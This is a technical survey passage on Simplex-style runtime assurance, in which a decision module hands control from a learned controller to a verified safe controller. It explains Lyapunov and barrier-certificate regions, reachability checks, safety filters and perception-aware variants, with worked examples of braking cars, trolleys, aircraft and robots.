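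The proof does make assumptions about everything else:

1. The plant starts inside R. If someone switches the system on when the car is already too close to the obstacle to stop, the induction has no first step.

2. The model of the plant is correct. The car's region R is wrong if the brakes deliver less than 5 m/s². Where wind, slope or load varies, engineers can allow for it by requiring that the next state lie in R for every disturbance within stated limits. The proof then holds within those limits. Mehmood and colleagues do not consider the need for an accurate model a great burden, since conventional control theory has it too.

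3. The state estimate is correct. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots, assume that a drone's state estimators are trustworthy and accurate within known bounds. Engineers can add such a bound to the margin, so if the measured distance may be 1 m too long, the car must switch 1 m earlier. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, dealt with larger errors in a laboratory where cars under computer control sometimes collided. She made the vision system report how sure it was of each car's position, and the system stopped any car whose position it did not know well.

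4. The switch happens in time. The decision module has to finish its check, and the chosen command has to reach the actuators, within the step that the proof allows for. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) therefore makes the interval between decisions part of what engineers must prove adequate. They also have to rule out a violation between two steps, because F gives only the state at the end of each. This is simple for the car: its distance to the obstacle never grows, so if there is a gap at the end of a step, there was one throughout.

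5. The safe controller and the decision module run as verified. A proof about the safe controller's code is worth little if the learned controller can overwrite its memory or use up its computing time. Sha asks for proof that neither can happen. *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* describes a stronger form of separation, in which engineers check the decision logic with a verification tool and then build it as hardware.

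Any of these assumptions can fail in practice, and a later section deals with the consequences.

### When the example car must brake

From 15 m/s the car needs 22.5 m to stop, so it might seem that the decision module can wait until the obstacle is 22.5 m away. But the module acts only once per step, and the learned controller may accelerate in the meantime. If it can accelerate at 2 m/s², then in one step of 0.1 s the car covers

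15 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.51 m

and reaches 15.2 m/s. From that speed it needs

15.2² / (2 × 5) = 23.10 m

to stop. The switch must therefore happen at 1.51 + 23.10 = 24.61 m. The extra 2.11 m consists of 1.51 m of travel and 0.60 m of additional stopping distance.

This limit applies to a decision module that receives only the state and so must allow for the worst possible command. A module that also receives the proposed command can simulate one step and switch later if the command is milder. The table gives the distance at which it must switch when the car is travelling at 15 m/s.

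| Proposed command | Distance covered in 0.1 s | Speed afterwards | Stopping distance from there | Switch at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 1.51 m | 15.2 m/s | 23.10 m | 24.61 m |
| Hold speed | 1.50 m | 15.0 m/s | 22.50 m | 24.00 m |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 1.49 m | 14.8 m/s | 21.90 m | 23.39 m |

Now suppose the learned controller has misclassified the obstacle as a shadow and keeps commanding acceleration. When the car is 25 m from the obstacle, the decision module allows the command, because after the next step the car will be 23.49 m away and would need 23.10 m to stop. One step later, the same command would leave the car 21.96 m away at 15.4 m/s, and it would need 23.72 m to stop. The module therefore blocks the command, the safe controller brakes from 23.49 m, and the car stops 39 cm from the obstacle.

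A decision module that compared only the current distance to the obstacle with the current stopping distance would have allowed that second step of acceleration, because the distance (23.49 m) was greater than the stopping distance (23.10 m). The car would then have hit the obstacle at about 15 km/h. A real design would also need more than 39 cm of clearance. Engineers can include this margin in the safe set S. If S requires at least 2 m of clearance, every switching distance grows by 2 m.

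The 24.61 m distance also depends on the brakes responding in the next step. If they take one step longer, the learned controller can accelerate for 0.2 s, and the car must switch at 26.76 m.

### Why the decision module needs no diagnosis

The decision module in the example did not determine why the learned controller issued the command to accelerate. It would have blocked the command at the same moment whether the cause was a shadow, a programming error or an attacker's sticker on the obstacle. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) used the same approach in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*, detecting software faults from how the plant's state changed over time, without inspecting the software.

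Sha uses a sorting program to explain why this suits control so well. A computer can run a fast, unverified sorting program, check whether its output is in order, and fall back on a slow, proven program if it isn't or if it comes too late. A steering command has no such test, since often nobody can say what the correct command would have been. The decision module instead predicts the state that a command leads to and accepts any command that keeps the plant recoverable.

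The same reasoning applies to components that are not software. After major surgery, patients may give themselves morphine by pressing a button on a pump. Nobody can verify that a patient will use the button safely, and an overdose can be fatal. As Druffel explains, the pump can limit the total dose over a given period according to the patient's weight, whatever the patient's reason for pressing the button. The architecture can handle a missing command as easily as a wrong one. In case a controller gets stuck in an endless loop, Mehmood and colleagues suggest a time limit, after which the decision module uses a default command.

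The yellow runway lines that caused Gupta and colleagues' classifier to fail would not affect a decision module that gets the aircraft's position from a reliable source other than the camera. Because the module works without a diagnosis, however, a switch gives little information about its cause. Engineers have to find out from the recordings whether the fault will pass or whether the learned controller needs retraining.

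### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only the requirements that define S. The example car's safe set accounts only for an obstacle ahead, so the proof would still hold if full braking caused the car behind to hit the example car. To prevent that too, engineers must add the car behind to the state and find a safe controller that avoids both collisions.

The architecture does not ensure a comfortable ride either. The decision module lets the learned controller drive poorly until the last step from which the car can recover, and then the safe controller brakes as hard as it can. The safe controller could brake more gently, but if it braked half as hard, the decision module would have to switch to it almost twice as far from the obstacle.

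The guarantee also does not ensure progress, since a car that never moves satisfies every safety requirement in the example. Mehmood and colleagues note that safety alone is trivial to achieve, because a decision module could reject every new command. They therefore prove a separate theorem, which they call transparency, that gives conditions under which the learned controller keeps control at every step. Each of its commands must leave the plant in a state from which a safe plan exists, the safe controller must find such a plan, and the decision module must accept it. These conditions are demanding, and if any of them fails, the system is still safe but may switch unnecessarily.

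Even a justified switch can end the task. The patrol drone of Desai and colleagues has to stop visiting its set of points in a city and land when its battery runs low. When the morphine pump reaches its limit, it stops the drug and alerts the nurses, and the patient may be in pain until they arrive. In the original Simplex design, according to Phan and colleagues, the safe controller keeps control permanently after a switch, so a single bad command could end the mission. Newer designs return control to the learned controller under conditions that a later section describes. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* adds the requirement that the safe controller bring the plant back to a lower-risk state within a fixed time, which helps with returning control.

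How often the safe controller interrupts the task depends largely on how much of the recoverable region engineers can identify. If they could prove recovery from 15 m/s only at distances above 40 m, the car would brake at 40 m for an obstacle that the learned controller might have steered around. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the size of the identified region as the main constraint on the switching logic.

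## Computing the recoverable region and the moment to switch

One formula describes the example car's recoverable region exactly, because the car moves along a line and its safe controller only brakes. Most plants have several state variables that affect one another, so engineers can only approximate the region. If their approximation is too large, the decision module relies on the safe controller in states from which that controller cannot recover. An approximation that is too small keeps the plant safe but makes the module switch away from the learned controller unnecessarily. A more precise calculation reduces both errors but may finish too late for the module to switch in time.

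To find the states from which the safe controller can recover, engineers look for proofs that cover whole sets of states at once. Simulating the controller from many individual starting states would take too long and leave gaps between them. In *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability*, Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2014) calculated how long simulation would take. With 11 state variables and 100 values for each, the grid has 10²² points, and at a microsecond per simulation the job would take 317 million years. A year of computing would allow about 17 values per variable, which for an angle means one every 20 degrees or so, and would not show what happens between those points.

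### Lyapunov functions

Yang, Islam and colleagues report in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* that the earliest switching conditions came from Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function V assigns each state an energy-like number that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls while the safe controller acts. Under the safe controller, a plant that starts in the set of states with V ≤ c cannot leave it, because V would have to rise. The set is a recoverable region if it contains no unsafe state and the actuators can deliver every command the safe controller gives inside it.

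Suppose a trolley on a rail has to stay within 1 m of a mark. Its state consists of its position x₁, measured from the mark in metres, and its velocity x₂ in metres per second. The motor can accelerate it by at most 1 m/s² in either direction, and the safe controller commands the acceleration

u = −x₁ − 2x₂

which pulls the trolley towards the mark and damps its motion. Engineers look for a function of the form V = xᵀPx, where x is the state and P a symmetric matrix. They find P by solving the Lyapunov equation

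AᵀP + PA = −Q.

The matrix A describes the motion under the safe controller and here has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, −2). Engineers may choose Q, and the identity matrix is a common choice. P then has the rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), so that

V = 1.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + 0.5x₂².

V changes at the rate −(x₁² + x₂²), so it falls in every state except at rest on the mark.

The motor limits the size of the region, because the proof assumes that the trolley accelerates at u. Among the states with V ≤ c, the largest command has magnitude 3√c. Setting this equal to the motor's limit of 1 gives c = 1/9. The certified region is therefore V ≤ 1/9, an ellipse that extends a third of a metre to either side of the mark. The decision module needs only a few multiplications to check whether a state is inside.

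Now let the trolley stand still 0.3 m from the mark. V is 1.5 × 0.3² = 0.135, which is more than 0.111, so the module rejects the state. But the safe controller has no trouble with it. The position follows

x₁(t) = 0.3(1 + t)e^(−t)

and the command is largest at the start, when it is 0.3 m/s², less than a third of what the motor can do. The controller recovers just as smoothly from rest anywhere within 1 m of the mark, yet the ellipse includes resting positions only up to 0.27 m.

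The method accepts or rejects all states with the same V together. It rejects the resting trolley because another state with V = 0.135 would overload the motor. In that state, the trolley is 0.12 m short of the mark, approaches it at 0.61 m/s and would need 1.10 m/s² of braking.

The function V = x₁² + x₂² works better. It changes at the rate −4x₂², so it never grows, and the motor's limit now allows c = 1/5. The circle includes the trolley at 0.3 m and other resting positions up to 0.45 m, though that is still less than half of what the controller can handle. In practice an optimiser searches for the largest ellipse and can choose the safe controller's gains at the same time. The elliptical shape still limits how much of the recoverable region can be covered, and this limitation gets worse as the number of state variables grows. Bak and colleagues illustrate this with the largest ball that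 fits inside a box, which fills 31% of the box in four dimensions but only 0.25% in ten.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate can have other shapes, and the plant does not have to settle at a target. It is a function B of the state with three properties:

- B is positive in every unsafe state.
- B is zero or negative in every state from which the plant may start.
- B never increases while the safe controller acts.

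A plant that starts with B ≤ 0 therefore keeps B ≤ 0 and never reaches an unsafe state. For the example car, with speed v and distance d, B = v²/10 − d has all three properties. B is positive once the car has hit the obstacle (d < 0), and it stays constant under full braking, as the spare distance does.

Yang and colleagues apply the method to a water tank whose controller switches between filling, a slow leak and fast draining. The water level rises and falls forever, so no Lyapunov function can prove that it settles, but a barrier certificate can prove that the tank neither overflows nor runs dry. In a system with several modes like this one, each mode may have its own B, provided that a change of mode never takes B from a safe value to a positive one.

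To find B, engineers assume that it is a polynomial and let a program search for the coefficients. The program tries to write the required inequalities as sums of squares, which cannot be negative. Because rounding errors can produce a false certificate, Yang and colleagues pass the result to a separate program that searches for a state in which one of the conditions fails. Others have used the sum-of-squares method on an industrial system with ten state variables, but it is not guaranteed to succeed. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, describe the search for a suitable barrier function as NP-hard.

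The certificate shows which states are recoverable, but the decision module must still check whether the next command could take the plant out of them. In Yang and colleagues' design, the module computes every state the plant could reach before the next decision. It lets the learned controller continue only if all of these states are safe and the plant is certain to end in a recoverable one. This calculation can be accurate because it covers such a short time. Recoverability has no time limit, so the module relies for that on the certificate, which engineers compute in advance.

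### Reachability analysis while the plant runs

Bak and colleagues also accept a state outside the Lyapunov ellipse if the safe controller is certain to bring the plant back inside without violating a constraint on the way. The trolley takes 0.27 seconds to get back inside its first ellipse from rest 0.3 m from the mark, and 2.3 seconds from rest at 1 m. A calculation that extends 2.3 seconds ahead could therefore accept every resting position within the permitted metre, provided its errors stay small. It can stop there because the Lyapunov proof covers everything that happens inside the ellipse.

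The decision module makes this calculation at run time, for the current state only. It predicts where the proposed command would take the plant and places a box around that state. It then bounds how fast each face of the box can move under the safe controller, moves the faces accordingly, and repeats both steps. If the whole box ends up inside the ellipse without touching a forbidden state, the learned controller keeps control. If time remains, the module halves the time step and repeats the calculation for a tighter result. It can stop at any deadline without endangering the plant, but a shorter calculation is more likely to reject a harmless command.

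The test case was an inverted pendulum with four state variables and a motor of limited strength. Bak and colleagues compared their region with the largest ellipsoid that the offline method could certify, and reported an improvement of 227%. The journal version, *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (2016), describes the region as over twice as large, so 227% probably means 2.27 times the ellipsoid's size. The best possible figure, estimated from simulations, was 247%. On either reading, the method found more than nine-tenths of the states from which the controller could recover. This is impressive for four variables, but the boxes become much too large over long horizons, so a plant that recovers slowly would gain less.

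The journal version also reports that the algorithm ran on ARM processors and small AVR microcontrollers. Guaranteeing when the calculation will finish is harder than running it on such a chip. *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* adapts an earlier algorithm so that engineers can calculate its worst-case execution time (WCET), the longest it could take to run. The smallest bound it reports, on an Infineon microcontroller, is 32.9 milliseconds. This would fit within the example car's 100-millisecond step, but not within the 2 milliseconds between checks on Nesti and colleagues' pendulum.

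### Checking a plan instead of a region

The methods so far require a safe controller with a proof. Mehmood and colleagues do without one by having the decision module check a complete plan at every step. In their black-box Simplex architecture, one step of the loop works like this:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. A backup controller, which may itself be a neural network, adds further commands that are meant to bring the plant into a harmless condition.
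3. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. It accepts the sequence if the plant stays safe throughout and can remain in the final condition forever.
4. If the module accepts the sequence, it stores it and applies the first command. Otherwise it applies the next command from the sequence it stored earlier.

When the example car is 25 m from the obstacle, the plan might be to accelerate for one step and then brake to a standstill. The module accepts this plan but rejects the same plan one step later, so the car brakes according to the stored plan and stops where it would with the ordinary Simplex architecture. However, the backup controller could also propose steering onto the hard shoulder, and the module could accept this at a distance from which braking alone would no longer be enough, without anyone having to compute a recoverable region for swerving.

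The plant must be able to remain safely in the final condition. A car can park and a drone can land, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so its plan might end in a circle that crosses nobody else's path. The system also needs a safe plan before it starts.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16 aircraft that fly towards each other from the edge of a circle. The backup controller was a set of neural networks that compress the tables of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks had not been proven safe, and most analysis of that system had considered only two aircraft. With three aircraft and the networks alone, two aircraft came within 175 feet of each other, well under the 500-foot threshold for a near mid-air collision. When the decision module enforced a separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft,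 both versions were safe, but the networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart and pushed them far off course. Adding the decision module reduced the closest approach to 1,600 feet and kept the aircraft much closer to their direct routes.

The largest test had 15 aircraft and 240 state variables, far beyond what the offline methods can handle, and the smallest separation was 1,500.5 feet. The test is weaker evidence that the method is fast enough. The simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so on a single processor it would run less than four times faster than real time for 15. At that speed, the module could simulate about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions, but the aircraft needed almost a minute to reach the centre of the circle. A real system would need many processors or a simpler model. If the check takes too long, the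 aircraft follow the stored plan and remain safe, but the learned controller no longer controls them.

Uncertainty is harder to deal with here than in the ordinary Simplex architecture, because a stored plan is a fixed list of commands that does not react to what the plant does. Small errors in the starting state therefore grow as the plan proceeds. If the example car's speed estimate is 0.1 m/s too low, a fixed braking plan leaves the car 0.3 m further on than expected. The decision module can allow for this by simulating a set of states instead of a single one. For seven simulated robots with 28 state variables between them, this took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop. Robots whose motion is linear are an easy case, and Mehmood, Bak and colleagues acknowledge in *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* that quick verification is in general a hard problem. They say the main drawback of the design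 is that the decision module is more complex.

### Several safe controllers with regions computed in advance

Another design does most of the computation at design time. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues describe it in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, and built it for a delivery robot that has to stay within 1 m of its planned path along a pavement. The state consists of the robot's sideways distance from the path and its heading error. The states the safe controller can recover from also depend on how sharply the path bends, so a single region for all bends would have to be small.

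The team first computes an ellipse that is valid for every permitted bend, using contraction analysis, which proves that any two neighbouring trajectories move closer together over time. Unlike the calculation for the trolley, contraction analysis can handle whole ranges of states and bends at once. The ellipse is small, as with the ordinary Lyapunov method, but it only has to serve as a target for the next stage.

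In that stage, the team divides the possible states into cells and the possible bends into narrow ranges. For each combination, a program calculates where the safe controller takes the robot in the next 3.5 seconds. The program represents the set of possible states by a Taylor model, which consists of a polynomial that follows the curved shape of the set and an interval that bounds the error. It accepts the cell if the robot stays within 1 m of the path and reaches the ellipse in time. Otherwise, it splits the cell and tries the parts separately. The computation takes about 100 minutes on a laptop for one safe controller, but it runs before the robot drives.

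On the road, the decision module looks up which bends lie ahead and keeps only the cells that the program accepted for all of them. It compares the predicted state with these cells, which is much faster than calculating reachability again. The robot also has two safe controllers, with target speeds of 1.0 m/s and 1.5 m/s. The slower one can recover from more states, while the faster one usually recovers sooner. The learned controller may continue as long as either of them could take over. After a switch, the robot can start with the slower controller, change to the faster one, and return control to the learned controller once the robot is inside the ellipse.

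In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, the team reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 m from the path in thousands of runs. Having two safe controllers let the decision module delay the switch until the robot was 0.44 m from the path on average, only a few centimetres farther than with the slower controller alone (0.41 m) or the faster one alone (0.39 m).

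In these simulations the decision module predicted a single 0.05-second step ahead. On the real robot that horizon was far too short, because the equations leave out wheel slip and motor delays. The table adds up the results for both safe controllers and their combination on three circular paths, with faults injected at random.

| Prediction | Interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
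|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

A longer prediction makes the module switch earlier, which uses up some of the room gained from the larger region. The margin this adds was also found by trial and error, and the proof does not cover it. There were no violations in 70 interventions, which is encouraging but compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 4%. Jäger and colleagues propose including wheel slip and motor delays in the offline calculation so that the margin can be proved too.

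They then let a neural network, trained on recordings of a person steering the robot, drive it along an urban test track. The module predicted 12 steps ahead. In three runs, excluding the start and finish, the safe controllers intervened about once per run, for roughly a second, and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path.

The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average over 81,749 steps. The slowest took 4.13 milliseconds, which is almost 150 times the average but less than a tenth of the 50 milliseconds available. The measurements do not prove that a decision could never take longer, and the team plans a formal timing analysis. The robot has a 12-core Intel processor, so the figures do not show how the method would perform on a microcontroller like the one in the WCET study.

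### Recovery by a deadline

Staying in the recoverable region keeps the plant safe, but it does not bring the plant back to normal by any particular time. In February 2026, Adhikary and Dey proposed a way to build a deadline into the safe controller from the start. They look for a controller and a Lyapunov function V that satisfy

V(next state) ≤ (1 − α) V(present state)

at every step, and calculate α from the deadline. Suppose the deviation has to shrink to 2% of its initial size within 5 seconds, or 50 steps of 0.1 s. V behaves like the square of the deviation, so it has to fall to 0.02² = 0.0004 of its initial value. This requires α = 14.5%. Within this constraint, an optimiser searches for the controller with the largest region that the plant never leaves.

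Such guarantees tend to overestimate the recovery time, just as ellipses tend to underestimate the recoverable region. The trolley's first function V falls by at least 44% a second, so it is guaranteed to reach 0.0004 of its initial value within 13.4 seconds. Starting from rest, the trolley actually takes 5.6 seconds to get there.

A tight deadline usually makes the region smaller, because a faster recovery needs stronger commands and these reach the actuators' limits sooner. Adhikary and Dey therefore design several safe controllers that run at different rates. A faster rate uses more processor time, so their scheme changes the rate according to the state and the processor time available. The scheme allows only certain changes, because switching between controllers that are each stable can make a system unstable.

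### Correcting the command instead of replacing it

When the decision module switches controllers, the command can jump from one extreme to the other. Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, mention a pacemaker that jumps from 65 to 120 beats a minute when it switches controllers, which can make the patient dizzy. Two alternatives avoid such jumps. One changes the learned controller's command only as much as necessary, and the other mixes it with the safe controller's command.

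A safety filter looks for the command closest to the proposed one that still keeps the plant safe. Most filters use a barrier function B, negative in safe states as before, and require that

dB/dt ≤ −αB.

B may then rise quickly while the plant is far from the boundary but must rise ever more slowly as it gets closer. For the example car, with B = v²/10 − d, this becomes a limit on the acceleration a:

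a ≤ −5 + 5α(d − v²/10)/v.

If the learned controller's command is within this limit, the filter passes it on. Otherwise, the filter applies the limit. The table compares the filter, using α = 1 per second, with an ordinary switch. In each row, the car is travelling at 15 m/s and the learned controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s².

| Distance to the obstacle | With switching | With the filter |
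|---|---|---|
| 50 m | accelerates at 2 m/s² | accelerates at 2 m/s² |
| 40 m | accelerates at 2 m/s² | accelerates at 0.8 m/s² |
| 30 m | accelerates at 2 m/s² | brakes at 2.5 m/s² |
| 25 m | accelerates at 2 m/s² | brakes at 4.2 m/s² |
| 24 m | brakes at 5 m/s² | brakes at 4.5 m/s² |

The filter is gentler, but it starts to restrict the learned controller at 43.5 m instead of 24.6 m. A larger α would delay the intervention and make it more abrupt.

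The car has only one command and one constraint, so the filter's calculation is trivial. With several of each, the filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and there may be no solution. For example, if traffic behind the car made it unsafe to brake harder than 3 m/s², no command would satisfy both constraints at 25 m. With a filter, this conflict may not appear until the car is on the road, whereas engineers building a Simplex architecture find it when they try to verify the safe controller. Mehmood and colleagues point out that their stored plan would still protect the plant in such a case.

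Jäger and colleagues add that for many nonlinear plants nobody can predict how long the optimisation will take. They also warn of chattering, in which small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly. This makes the commands jerky and wears out the actuators.

The other alternative, blending, applies a weighted average of the two controllers' commands:

u = (1 − w) × learned command + w × safe command.

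An ordinary switch changes w from 0 to 1 in one step, whereas blending changes it gradually. Ramakrishna and colleagues tried blending on DeepNNCar, a small remote-controlled car. One controller was a neural network that turned camera images directly into steering commands, and the other found the lane with conventional image processing. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error from rewards, chose the weights. The car left the track 60% less often and drove faster than with the neural network alone. The comparison does not show that blending is better than switching, because the baseline had no safe controller.

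The main weakness of blending is that averaging two good commands can produce a bad one. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, equal weights send the car straight into it. The safety proof covers only the safe controller's own commands, so engineers need a new proof for every mixture the system might use. Jäger and colleagues consider such proofs demanding and note that they may force the safe controller to step in earlier than necessary. DeepNNCar had no such proof, and a learned component chose the weights. Ramakrishna and colleagues therefore restrict their method to systems that can tolerate occasional violations, such as a model car that sometimes leaves its track.

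## When the assumptions behind the safe controller fail

The proof behind a Simplex architecture holds whatever the learned controller does, but it assumes that the rest of the system works as expected. The example car can still crash if its sensors miss the obstacle, if damage changes how it moves, or if the learned software slows down the computer that both controllers share. Researchers have proposed a remedy for each of these failures, but each remedy relies on further assumptions.

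### Obstacles the safe controller cannot see

If both controllers rely on the same neural network to find obstacles, both will drive into any obstacle that it misses. Perception Simplex, an architecture for self-driving cars, therefore gives the safety layer a detector of its own. As Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Synergistic Simplex*, this detector uses LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, and a classical geometric algorithm that groups the measured points into objects. The algorithm is simple enough to analyse. It is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y satisfies

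y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. An obstacle farther away has to be taller.

This limit also caps the speed at which the guarantee holds. With the invented values k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 m, the detector is certain to find a 30 cm obstacle within 20 m and a 50 cm obstacle within 40 m. If the example car needs one step of 0.1 s to react, it can stop within 20 m from at most 13.6 m/s and within 40 m from at most 19.5 m/s. The guarantee therefore does not cover a 30 cm obstacle at the car's usual 15 m/s. Engineers must choose the smallest obstacle that matters before they set the speed limit.

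The learned system drives the car while the safety layer checks for critical obstacles that the learned system has missed. When the safety layer finds one, it brakes to a full stop, which is its only override. Its detector registers obstacles but does not identify them. The detector also has no information about lanes, so the safety layer may stop the car for an obstacle in the next lane.

### Letting the two layers exchange information

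Bansal and colleagues developed Synergistic Simplex to reduce these unnecessary stops. It lets the learned system try again before the safety layer overrides it:

1. The learned system proposes an action. If the safety layer can verify that the action meets all safety constraints, the car carries it out.
2. Otherwise the safety layer sends the constraints, such as the position of the missed obstacle, to the learned system, which computes a new action.
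3. If the new action passes the same check, the car carries it out. If not, the safety layer brakes.

Every possible outcome is safe, because the car carries out either an action that has passed the check or the safety layer's own safe action. However, the proof leaves out the time the second computation takes. The example car travels 1.5 m in each step it waits, so a real system needs a deadline after which it brakes without a new proposal.

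The safety layer also receives information from the learned system, which safety standards normally prohibit. Bansal and colleagues represent the driving software as a graph, with an arrow from each function to every function that depends on it. A fault can spread along the arrows, so whether the safety layer may use a learned output depends on the output's position in the graph relative to the learned obstacle detector.

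| Relation to the learned obstacle detector | Example | May the safety layer use it? |
|---|---|---|
| No path of arrows between them in either direction | Lane detection | Yes |
| The obstacle detector depends on it | Image preprocessing | No, because one fault could disable both obstacle detectors |
| It depends on the obstacle detector | Route planning | Not for now, because the link would create a loop that the analysis does not cover |

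The safety layer can use the learned lane boundaries. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores obstacles farther to the side.

If only the learned obstacle detector fails, the car is as safe as with Perception Simplex. The two designs differ when lane detection fails as well. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault leads to a wrong driving decision directly, f₂ the probability that the obstacle fault does so if nothing stops it, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault also misleads the safety layer. The probability of a wrong decision is then

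- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ without a safety layer,
- f₁ with Perception Simplex,
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex.

With f₁ = 0.1 and f₂ = f₃ = 0.5, these come to 55%, 10% and 32.5%. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but that is true only if f₃ is small. When f₃ = 1, the safety layer gives no protection against this double fault.

They reply that neither design guarantees safety when lane detection fails, and that a car with wrong lane boundaries is in danger anyway. They compare assuming that lane detection works to the usual assumption that the brakes work, although a learned function is generally less dependable than brakes. Their definition of independence also allows lane detection and obstacle detection to share an input, so a low sun could disrupt both at once. In their main experiments, a single end-to-end network produced both outputs.

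Those experiments used a driving simulator with no other traffic and clear daylight. To imitate a missed obstacle, the team recorded the learned system's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the learned system running on its own crashed in all ten runs. Neither Simplex design crashed, but neither finished the route, because each run ended once the car had braked to a stop. When the obstacle was in the next lane, no car crashed. Perception Simplex finished the route in one run out of ten and Synergistic Simplex in seven. The samples are small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

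The network in those runs could not accept external constraints, so the team tested recomputation in another simulator with a different planner. In 29 of 39 runs, the planner changed lanes before the safety layer had to brake, and the car completed the route. The team reports no runs of this planner without the link, so it is unclear how much the link contributed. Nobody has yet tested both links in one driving system. The guarantee also assumes that sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away from the car, so it does not cover crossing pedestrians or oncoming traffic.

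### Damage that changes the plant

A safe controller that sees every obstacle can still fail if the plant no longer moves as its model predicts. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, write the plant's motion as

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + σ

where A and B are the known model and σ is everything that the model does not explain. In a healthy plant σ is small, and damage makes it larger. Their example is a cart whose damaged wheels have more friction.

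An uncertainty monitor estimates σ by comparing the plant's motion with the motion the model predicts for the command it was sent. If the model predicts that the example car will accelerate at 1 m/s² but the car accelerates at only 0.4 m/s², σ is −0.6 m/s². The monitor also filters out fast fluctuations. Because the comparison uses the command that was sent, the estimate remains correct even when the learned controller sends random commands. The decision module switches when the estimate exceeds what normal modelling errors could cause, or when the state is about to leave the recoverable region.

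After the switch, the safe controller uses the estimate to cancel most of the effect of the damage. Wang and colleagues prove that the damaged plant then stays within a distance ε of the path that the ideal model would follow. They shrink the recoverable region by ε on every side to account for this difference. For the trolley in the previous section, whose certified region was a circle of radius 0.45, an ε of 0.1 would leave about 60% of the area. Engineers have to state in advance how severe the damage could be, and if they allow for too much damage, no region is left.

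In 5,000 simulated flights with different starting states and failure times, the monitor detected a change in the aircraft's dynamics within 0.2 s in 99.9% of cases. It missed a disturbance that oscillated 150 times a second, because the filter removed most of it. The decision module would still switch at the edge of the recoverable region, but later. The monitor is designed not to respond to software faults. In another simulation, the learned controller began to send random commands at 0.25 s, and the module switched at 0.56 s because the aircraft had reached the edge of the region. Engineers can later use the monitor's alarms to help find the cause of a switch, since an alarm indicates physical damage and a switch without one usually indicates a software fault.

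All of these results come from simulations. The proof assumes that sensors and actuators still work, so it does not cover the earlier example in which the car's brakes lose half their force. Wang and colleagues also keep the safety limits fixed, although they expect serious damage to change them.

### Forbidden regions that change at run time

Safety limits can change even when nothing is broken, for instance when something blocks a path that was clear. The region that engineers certified in advance may then include states that are now forbidden. Computing a new safe controller for the new limits usually takes too long, so *Emergency-Brake Simplex* (Shen and Wang, 2025) keeps the existing controller and moves its target.

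The trolley illustrates the idea. Suppose it is 0.1 m to the right of its mark and moving left at 0.3 m/s when something blocks the rail 0.25 m to the left of the mark. With V = x₁² + x₂², the safe controller keeps the state inside a circle around the target that passes through the present state. The circle around the mark has a radius of

√(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32

and reaches past the obstruction, so the proof no longer rules out a collision. If the controller instead aims for the trolley's present position, the radius is 0.3 and the circle ends 0.2 m to the left of the mark. The trolley is provably safe again, and the controller's gains have not changed.

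Shen and Wang use an optimiser to choose as the target the smallest region that contains the present state and avoids everything forbidden, because a small region is less likely to overlap with the next change. In their simulations, finding a new target was 100 to 10,000 times faster than redesigning the controller. With a deadline of 1.5 s, their method succeeded in 49.44% of cases and redesign in none. Even that deadline would be too long for many driving emergencies, since the example car travels 22.5 m in 1.5 s. The method also assumes a linear plant, straight boundaries around the permitted region, and a present state that is still permitted.

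### Two controllers on one computer

The learned controller can also interfere with the safe controller if they share a computer. Separate computers would prevent this but add weight and use more power. Nesti and colleagues ran both controllers on one chip under a hypervisor, software that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines.

For the laboratory pendulum, the learned controller, a neural network, ran under Linux with three processor cores and 2 GB of memory. The safe controller and the decision module shared one core and 256 MB under a small operating system built for predictable timing. Only the safe side could read the sensors or drive the motor. It sent the state to the network through one channel and received the proposed command through another. The decision module also checked that the command was fresh, so a network that crashed or fell behind would trigger a switch to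 the safe controller, as would a dangerous state.

The safe side's test for the recoverable region took at most 0.4 microseconds over 10,000 samples. The network was much slower, and its slowest command arrived only 0.024 milliseconds before the deadline. A late command would not be dangerous as long as the decision module detected it.

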